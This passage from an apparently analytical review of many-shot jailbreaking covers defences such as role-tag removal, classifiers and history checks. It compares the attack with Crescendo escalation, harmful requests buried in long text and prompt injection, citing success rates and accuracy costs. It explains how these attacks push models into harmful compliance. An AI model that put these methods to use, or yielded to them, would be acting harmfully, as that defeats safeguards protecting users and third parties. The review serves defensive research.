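A simpler explanation is recency, meaning that the last thing a model reads before replying has an outsized influence on the reply. This fits the warnings on Claude 2.0, which worked without any example of a refusal, and Lowet and Kurzeja's finding that a safety instruction weakens as more text separates it from the attack. Simple copying of the refusal doesn't fit, because the model still answered harmless questions after reading the same refusal. The exchange more likely reminds the model which requests to refuse.

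Nobody has tested recency directly. One useful experiment would be to place the refusal between the last harmful shot and the request, where it would be almost as recent as in SafeEnd but could affect the request's activations. Another would be to follow the request with a harmless exchange of the same length, to see how much of the benefit comes from interrupting the pattern. Chen and colleagues plotted the request's drift only under attack. The same plot with the defence in place would show whether the defence reverses any of that drift.

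The paper gives the input as the shots, then the request, then the refusal, but doesn't specify which role tags surround the added exchange. If the refusal is a separate assistant turn, the conversation ends on an assistant turn, which some current interfaces no longer accept. A developer could put the exchange inside the user's message instead, but the model might then treat it as something the user wrote.

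Some interfaces let a developer add late reminders with more authority than user text. In September 2026, Anthropic introduced a test version of system messages that a developer can insert partway through a conversation and that apply only to the current turn (*Claude Platform release notes*, 2026). Their stated purpose is to stop reminders from piling up in the history, but they would also suit a warning that has to stay near the end of the conversation.

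### Removing the role tags

A company that hosts a model can delete the genuine role tags from anything a user types, so an attacker can only use imitation ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, this alone stopped nearly all answers to harmful requests at the longest prompts. It was much less effective against insults, where the untuned model still misbehaved in more than half of the cases. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that some of the benefit came from the model's weakness, because an 8-billion-parameter model may be unable to interpret the imitation tags. They expect removal to help less in larger models. The experiments on Claude 2.0 are consistent with this, since unfamiliar tags made the attack slightly more effective there.

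Deleting fake tags also covers only one route. When a program sends a conversation through an API as a list of messages, the provider puts genuine tags around each one, including assistant messages that the program's author made up, so there are no fake tags to delete. The owner of an open model also can't control what other people delete when they run it on their own computers, so Ackerman and Panickssery recommend fine-tuning for those models.

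### Filters on the way in and out

Filters that read the prompt can miss a many-shot attack even though it contains hundreds of harmful answers. The simplest kind measures how improbable the text is, not how harmful, and blocks gibberish, which catches some computer-generated attacks. Fabricated dialogue is fluent, and in tests by Chen and colleagues such a filter lowered the attack's success rate on Llama only from 63.5% to 56.5%. Classifiers trained to recognise harmful content should do better, but in the *LongGuard* tests they missed more of it as the input grew.

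A classifier that reads only the reply avoids that problem, because the reply is no longer after 256 shots than after one. It could also provide the floor K in the power law that training didn't. A harmful answer reaches the user only if the model writes it and the classifier misses it. If the classifier misses 5% of harmful answers regardless of the prompt, no more than 5% of harmful requests can succeed, even if the model complies every time. A 5% success rate corresponds to an NLL of 3.0, so the system as a whole would have a K of at least 3.0. Anil and colleagues wrote that an effective solution should reduce the exponent or raise K, and they were looking for one in training. This floor holds only if an attacker can't use the prompt to shape replies that the classifier will miss.

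Anthropic's interface shows signs of such checks. A refusal can arrive before any output or partway through a reply, and it can carry a category such as "bio". This suggests that classifiers run beside the model, though the release notes don't describe the mechanism. The notes do suggest that some refusals are mistaken. In September 2026, Anthropic resumed charging for refusals that arrive before any output, but only in three categories where it measures few false positives. False positives are presumably more common in the other categories. The notes give no many-shot success rate, so how much these checks help against this attack is unknown.

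Since August 2026, organisations on Anthropic's enterprise plan have been able to add a check that holds each prompt until their own security server approves or rejects it.

### Limits on writing the history

The attack would be much harder if a provider accepted only assistant turns that its model had written. Anthropic's documents contain no such general rule, but the company has begun to check part of the conversation history.

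Anthropic's recent models produce thinking blocks, records of the model's reasoning that a program sends back with the rest of the conversation. With Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic started checking whether anything before a thinking block had been changed. For new accounts, a request with an altered history returned an error by default. Anthropic extended the check to every account in November with Claude Fable 5.2.

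This protects the integrity of genuine conversations, but it applies only when a request includes a thinking block. A developer can still supply sample replies without one, so it does not guarantee that every assistant turn is genuine. Anthropic does not present it as a defence against jailbreaks.

Another change in November 2026, an optional test feature, keeps the conversation on Anthropic's servers so that a program sends only the new messages. The feature is meant to improve speed, but it could eventually do more against many-shot jailbreaking, because a provider that holds the record can know which replies its own model wrote and could in principle mark the rest as coming from outside. Making the feature compulsory would cause problems for the many developers who have ordinary reasons to edit the history.

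## How it compares with other attacks that use long contexts

Like many-shot jailbreaking, several other attacks make a model more likely to do something harmful by changing the text around a request. They differ in who wrote that text, whether it is harmful, and what is added as it gets longer. Some use replies that the model really gave, and others use long text that contains no replies. If providers accepted only assistant turns that their own model wrote, they would stop fabricated dialogue from getting through as conversation history, but they would not block these other attacks.

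| Attack | Who wrote the earlier text | Is it harmful? | What grows with length | Explanation that could cover it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot jailbreaking | The attacker | Yes | Examples of compliance | Inferred task or temporary fine-tuning, perhaps with a length effect |
| Gradual escalation | The user and the model | Mostly not, until late | The model's own text on the subject | Inferred task or temporary fine-tuning, in a modified form |
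| New harmful questions after a first success | The attacker and the model | Yes | Harmful answers the model has given | Inferred task or temporary fine-tuning |
| Harmful request in long harmless text | The attacker | No | Text on a related subject | Length effect, if the subject also matters |
| Instructions hidden in documents | A third party | Only the instruction, if that | Text around the instruction | None fully; length might contribute |

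### The model's own answers as precedent

Crescendo, which uses innocent-looking questions, is the best-known form of gradual escalation. In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) attribute its success to a model's tendency to follow patterns and to attend to recent text, especially text it wrote itself. They ran the attack by hand on the leading chat models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra, and it worked on nearly every task within four attempts.

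The researchers looked for the cause in a mild example, a three-turn conversation that ends with Llama 2 70B writing a paragraph containing a swear word. The first two requests are about the history of swearing. To estimate compliance with the third, they compared the probabilities that the reply would begin with "Sure" and with "I", the usual first word of this model's refusals. Estimated compliance was 99.9% after both earlier turns, but 17.3% without the first.

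Compliance fell below 1% when the last request named the word instead of referring back to the model's previous answer, with both earlier turns left unchanged.

Many-shot jailbreaking differs in an important way, because its final request is openly harmful and stays the same while the history changes. In this example, the history alone could not get an explicit request answered. The attack worked only when the user's last message referred to the model's own earlier text for the objectionable part. The example covers one swear word and one model from 2023, which is a narrow basis for a general claim. However, the result agrees with Bullwinkel and colleagues' measurements of model internals, in which a Crescendo history made a harmful answer look less harmful to a classifier.

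A second experiment looks more like many-shot jailbreaking. Russinovich and colleagues restored the model's previous answer one sentence at a time and found that the probability of compliance generally rose with each sentence. It still approached 100% when they removed the most influential sentence, so no single sentence was responsible. The probability stopped rising where the model's answer included a reminder that the word was controversial.

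The Bayesian explanation could account for this if each sentence is evidence that swearing is normal in the conversation. The two-task version explains it less well, because a model following either task would answer a harmless question, so the early turns are not evidence for either task. Length is probably not the cause, because the automated version of Crescendo stops after ten rounds.

That version also deletes any question the model refuses, along with the refusal. The model wrote every reply in the final history, but the attacker chose which ones to keep. This reduces the disadvantage of using a real conversation instead of an invented one.

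More turns seem to help the attacker. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared multi-turn conversations with single-turn attacks that had the same harmful aims, and found that success rose with the number of turns. But a longer conversation also lets the attacker approach the request more gradually, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more earlier answers.

### New harmful questions after a first success

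An attacker using escalation usually seeks one harmful answer. *Many-Turn Jailbreaking* covers what happens after the attacker gets it. The researchers used four existing attacks on 320 requests from HarmBench, then asked a second question with no new attack. They tested 14 open models and Claude 3 Sonnet, all from 2024 or earlier.

Follow-up questions related to the first request succeeded 53% to 65% of the time on average, depending on the first attack. (The paper's text gives 30% to 40%, which does not match its table.) The rate for Claude 3 Sonnet was much lower, at 10% to 18%. These figures count only conversations in which the first attack succeeded, and the follow-ups mostly asked the model to expand on what it had just written. A model that has already given a harmful answer may elaborate on it without having become more willing to answer harmful questions in general.

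Unrelated questions are a better test of that. Their average success rate was between 20% and 29%, but this includes conversations in which the first attack had failed. On average, the first attack failed and the second question got a harmful answer in 9% to 11% of cases. If both sets of figures are shares of all the unrelated questions, between a third and a half of the harmful second answers had no harmful first answer to copy.

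Some models would also have answered without any precedent. After three of the four attacks, Vicuna 7B answered 16% to 18% of the unrelated questions. Wei and colleagues had measured 19% for Vicuna on HarmBench with no attack. The two projects may have used different versions of the model, but the comparison suggests the earlier turn added little or nothing in those cases. Where it did add something, the cause could be the attack text from the first turn, which was still in the context, rather than the harmful answer.

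The researchers also extended some conversations to five turns. Llama 2 7B answered 3.75% of questions at the second turn, 78% at the third, 80% at the fourth and 67% at the fifth. The figures for the last three turns appear to cover only conversations in which the model had already answered at the second turn. If so, about 3% of conversations produced harmful answers at both the second and third turns. Selecting conversations in which the model had already answered would produce such a jump even if answering one question had no effect on the next. Among the selected conversations, the success rate did not keep rising with the number of turns, but five turns are too few to rule out a slow increase of the kind found with hundreds of fabricated exchanges.

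### A harmful request in long harmless text

*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* surrounds the request with informative passages on related subjects, written by a language model. The passages contain no dialogue or harmful answers. The researchers compared this attack with many-shot prompts on 80 HarmBench requests, using the benchmark's own classifier to judge the responses. The table gives success rates in percent.

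| Model | Request alone | Long harmless text | Many-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7 | 58.8 | 45.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.7 | 42.5 | 22.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 58 | 54.5 | 12.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23 | 28.8 | 50.0 |

Harmless text more than doubled the success rate on Llama and had little effect on Gemini. Mistral refused less often as the text grew, but the success rate fell slightly because the model also became worse at producing the requested content.

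The position of the request mattered a great deal. With about 20,000 tokens of text, the attack worked best on Llama and Qwen when the request came first. As the request moved towards the end, Llama refused steadily more often and the attack's success rate steadily fell. Qwen refused least when the request was in the middle, but it also gave the fewest harmful answers there, apparently because it often missed the request. A browser agent built on GPT-4o was also more likely to carry out a harmful task when the task came at the start of the prompt.

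*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* presents length itself as a main cause of the loss of safety, but its control experiment suggests that the length of related text matters more than length alone. When the researchers replaced the related passages with unrelated web-page code, the effect on Llama was far weaker at comparable lengths. They suggest that a model attends to related text and so has less attention left for the harmful request, while it largely ignores unrelated text. They also point out that in safety training a refusal normally comes immediately after the request, whereas in this attack thousands of tokens separate the two.

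So the result supports a length effect for this attack, provided the text is related to the request. It doesn't show that fabricated compliance works in the same way. A many-shot prompt contains hundreds of examples of an assistant complying, which the harmless passages lack. It also puts the request last, and harmless text helped the attacker less with the request at the end than at the start. The models also differ in which attack affects them more. Harmless text raised Qwen's rate by 19 points, while many-shot prompts barely changed it. For Gemini, many-shot prompts had a much larger effect than harmless text. If length explained both attacks, a model that was weak against one should usually be weak against the other.

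However, the many-shot column is weak evidence. Mistral answered 58% of the requests when they were sent alone and only 12.5% after many-shot prompts, so either the examples made the model more careful or, more probably, the long prompts made its answers worse. The figure for Qwen is also well below the 39.5% that Chen and colleagues report on the same benchmark.

### Instructions hidden in documents

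In prompt injection, someone other than the user or developer hides an instruction in text that the model reads for a task, such as a web page to summarise or an email to sort, hoping the model will carry it out. The user is the victim of this attack, whereas in the other attacks the user wants the harmful answer.

An instruction planted in a document doesn't have to look harmful. Forwarding an email is an ordinary task, and it becomes harmful only because the wrong person asked for it. Training a model to refuse dangerous questions would therefore do little against such an instruction. The model has to recognise whose instructions count, which is closer to the problem of role tags than to that of refusal. The attack also doesn't need the many bad examples used in many-shot jailbreaking, since a single sentence can carry the instruction.

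Length could still matter to prompt injection, for instance if a long document weakened the developer's warning not to obey instructions found in it. The experiments on long text don't show whether this happens. Hadeliya and colleagues mention AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, but the padding in their own tests contained no planted commands. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* used passages meant to rule out prompt injection as a reason for the attack's success.

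The evidence is still preliminary for agents with long histories of their own. The same team found that OpenAI's o3 was more likely to comply with a harmful task inside a long multi-turn record than with a direct request. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that failures to refuse became more common as the number of tool calls rose, and less common when the researchers repeated the original request.

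### Success rates on the same models

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* gives the most direct comparison of many-shot and escalation attacks, because Chen and colleagues ran both on the same four models and judged both with Llama Guard 3. X-Teaming is an escalation attack in which several cooperating models plan and adapt the conversation. These are the success rates, in percent, with no defence added.

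| Model | Benchmark | Many-shot | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 63.5 | 77.0 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 74.8 | 86.2 | 88.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | HarmBench | 39.5 | 48.8 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AdvBench | 43.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |
| GPT-4o | HarmBench | 10.2 | 46.0 | 89.3 |
| GPT-4o | AdvBench | 10.1 | 100.0 | 96.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | HarmBench | 10.5 | 57.0 | 36.4 |
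| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AdvBench | 10.2 | 88.9 | 95.7 |

On the two small open models, the three attacks had fairly similar success rates. On the two commercial models, many-shot prompts succeeded about 10% of the time, while the escalation attacks succeeded between 36% and 100% of the time. A strengthened form of the many-shot attack was barely more effective on the commercial models, succeeding just under 11% of the time.

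One possible reason is that commercial developers have trained or filtered against conspicuous long runs of harmful examples, but have had less success with conversations that look harmless until late. The many-shot prompts may also have been short. The paper gives an average input of 2,649 tokens for GPT-4o, far less than the longest prompts used on Claude 2.0. Length is probably not the whole reason, because Gemini 2.5 Flash remained resistant at 256 shots.

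The attacks also differ in how many attempts they allow. In an escalation attack, the attacker reads each reply and adjusts the next message, whereas in a many-shot attack, the attacker writes the whole prompt before the model answers. Ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each would succeed at least once 65% of the time, so extra attempts alone could produce a gap in success rates as large as some of those in the table.

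In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared five multi-turn attacks, including Crescendo and X-Teaming, on 159 HarmBench requests. When they gave every attack the same number of turns, retries and strategies, the ranking changed substantially and some methods lost much of their lead. The measured success rates also changed when different judges scored the same replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the results from automatic scorers did not always match the team's definition of a successful attack, so they carried out the conversations for their main analysis by hand.

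The older comparison by Russinovich and colleagues shows how much the count depends on the number of attempts. They made ten attempts at each of 50 AdvBench tasks and used GPT-4 as the judge. They wrote their own version of many-shot jailbreaking, with 100 examples, because no public code existed.

| Model | Attack | Average over attempts (%) | At least one success in ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Many-shot | 37.0 | 86.0 |
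| GPT-4 | Crescendo | 56.2 | 98.0 |
| Gemini Pro | Many-shot | 35.4 | 88.0 |
| Gemini Pro | Crescendo | 82.6 | 100.0 |

Crescendo scores higher than many-shot jailbreaking on both measures, by 19 points on one and 12 on the other when the target is GPT-4. Part of this advantage comes from more searching, because each Crescendo attempt could run to ten rounds and rephrase questions that the model refused. Crescendo's inventors also ran the comparison themselves.

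### How accurate the answers are

Success rates don't show whether a harmful answer is any good. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this without having to assess real harmful instructions. They made models refuse harmless questions that have known answers, in biology and mathematics, then attacked the models and marked the replies. In most tests the refusals came from a system prompt or from fine-tuning. They define the loss of accuracy, which they call the jailbreak tax, as

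tax = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀

where A₀ is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse the subject and A₁ is its accuracy on the questions it answers under attack. A tax of zero means that the attack costs nothing in accuracy.

Many-shot prompts with 50, 100 and 200 examples largely preserved accuracy. An attack called PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on school mathematics problems by up to 91%, from 94% to about 8%. On the larger Llama 3.1 405B, many-shot jailbreaking and a simple counter-instruction in the system prompt were the only attacks that consistently preserved accuracy.

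A many-shot prompt leaves the wording of the final question unchanged, whereas attacks that rewrite the question can lose or distort information that the model needs. The model's answers to many-shot prompts are still not always right. In one example with 100 shots, the model agreed to solve a problem about smuggled cargo but misapplied a series of pay rises and answered 7 kilograms instead of 20.

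The result is also some evidence against the idea that many-shot prompts work by confusing the model. Hadeliya and colleagues found that very long padding both changed refusals and hurt performance on harmless tasks. If 200 examples weakened refusal through the same sort of confusion, accuracy should have fallen too. It mostly didn't, which fits a change of task better than a general decline. But 200 short problems make a much shorter prompt than 100,000 tokens of padding, and the solved examples may have improved the model's answers enough to hide a small loss.

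An attack can produce accurate answers even if it usually fails. When a system prompt told Llama 3.1 70B to refuse biology questions, many-shot prompts got it to answer fewer than 20% of them. The tax compares the model's accuracy on only the questions it answered with its baseline accuracy on all of them. If the model was more willing to answer easy questions, Nikolić and colleagues would have underestimated the loss.
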